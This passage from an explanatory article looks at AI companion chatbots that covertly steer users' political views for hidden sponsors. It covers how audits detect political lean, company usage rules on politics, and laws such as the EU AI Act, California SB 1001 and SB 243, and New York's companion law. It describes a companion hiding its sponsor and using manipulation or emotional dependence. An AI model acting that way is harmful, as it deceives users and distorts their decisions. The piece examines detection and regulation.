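Publishing system prompts, as xAI promised to do after the Grok episode, would make some of this easier. But a company can also change a model through training, or adjust the numbers inside it as Kirk and colleagues did, and neither change would show up in the prompt. An auditor can detect the result of any of these methods by comparing answers, but can't establish whether a political lean was deliberate or accidental.

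Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind for a companion app. Velez and colleagues argue that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers, so a company that wanted a large effect would be more likely to be exposed. Audits are most useful for detecting subtle persuasion, which users are unlikely to report.

### Company rules on politics

Some AI companies restrict how customers can use their models for politics. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy bars political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in September 2025, but continued to forbid uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target particular voters.

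These rules could stop a campaign that builds a companion on one of those companies' models, if the company notices. Anthropic had to look beyond individual conversations to spot the fraudulent dating apps, and a political companion might be just as hard to detect. The rules don't apply to someone who runs a downloadable model, and because they govern customers, they offer little protection if the company itself decides to promote a political view.

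### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning the manipulation itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if the same harm requirement is met.

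A companion that hides a political sponsor could count as using a deceptive technique under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, but proving significant harm would be much harder. Covert argument had little or no effect on the imaginary vote in Velez and colleagues' experiment, and the Act doesn't specify whether changing somebody's vote harms them. Article 5 therefore seems more likely to apply to a companion that pushes someone towards violence than to one that tries to shift their views on rent control.

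The Act also treats AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which triggers duties such as risk management and human oversight. These rules would suit political steering better than Article 5 because they don't require proof of harm, but a company that hides its political aim is unlikely to register its companion as a tool for influencing votes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

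Other laws mostly deal with disclosure and safety.

| Law | In force since | Main requirements | Would it reach political steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Possibly, in severe cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Only if the bot poses as a person |
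| California's bot law, SB 1001 | July 2019 | No bots that hide what they are and deceive people to influence a vote or a sale | Yes, if the bot poses as a person |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclosure where users might think the companion is human; a plan for suicidal users; extra protection for minors | Hardly |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Reminders that the companion is not human; a plan for suicidal users | Hardly |
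| China's rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | Limits on emotional manipulation and induced dependence | Possibly, if the steering works through emotional manipulation |

California's older law is the only one in the table that mentions votes. It could apply to a bot like the one activists used on Tinder in 2017, if the people it messaged were in California. The law doesn't apply to a companion that its user knows is an AI, and it refers to influencing a vote, which is narrower than encouraging a general distrust of landlords or officials.

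SB 243 applies to companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. New York requires operators to remind users of any age that they are talking to an AI, at the start of an interaction and then at least every three hours. Neither law deals with political content or hidden sponsors.

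China's rules cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship and care. According to Tan and colleagues, the rules address emotional manipulation, induced dependence and damage to users' real relationships. Limits on dependence could weaken political steering by making it harder to build the bond in the first place. But the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is part of the government, so the rules offer little protection against steering that the government wants.

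In New York, the woman's companion would have to remind her every three hours that it isn't human. But no companion law in New York or California would require a landlords' association to disclose that it had paid for the character arguing against rent control.
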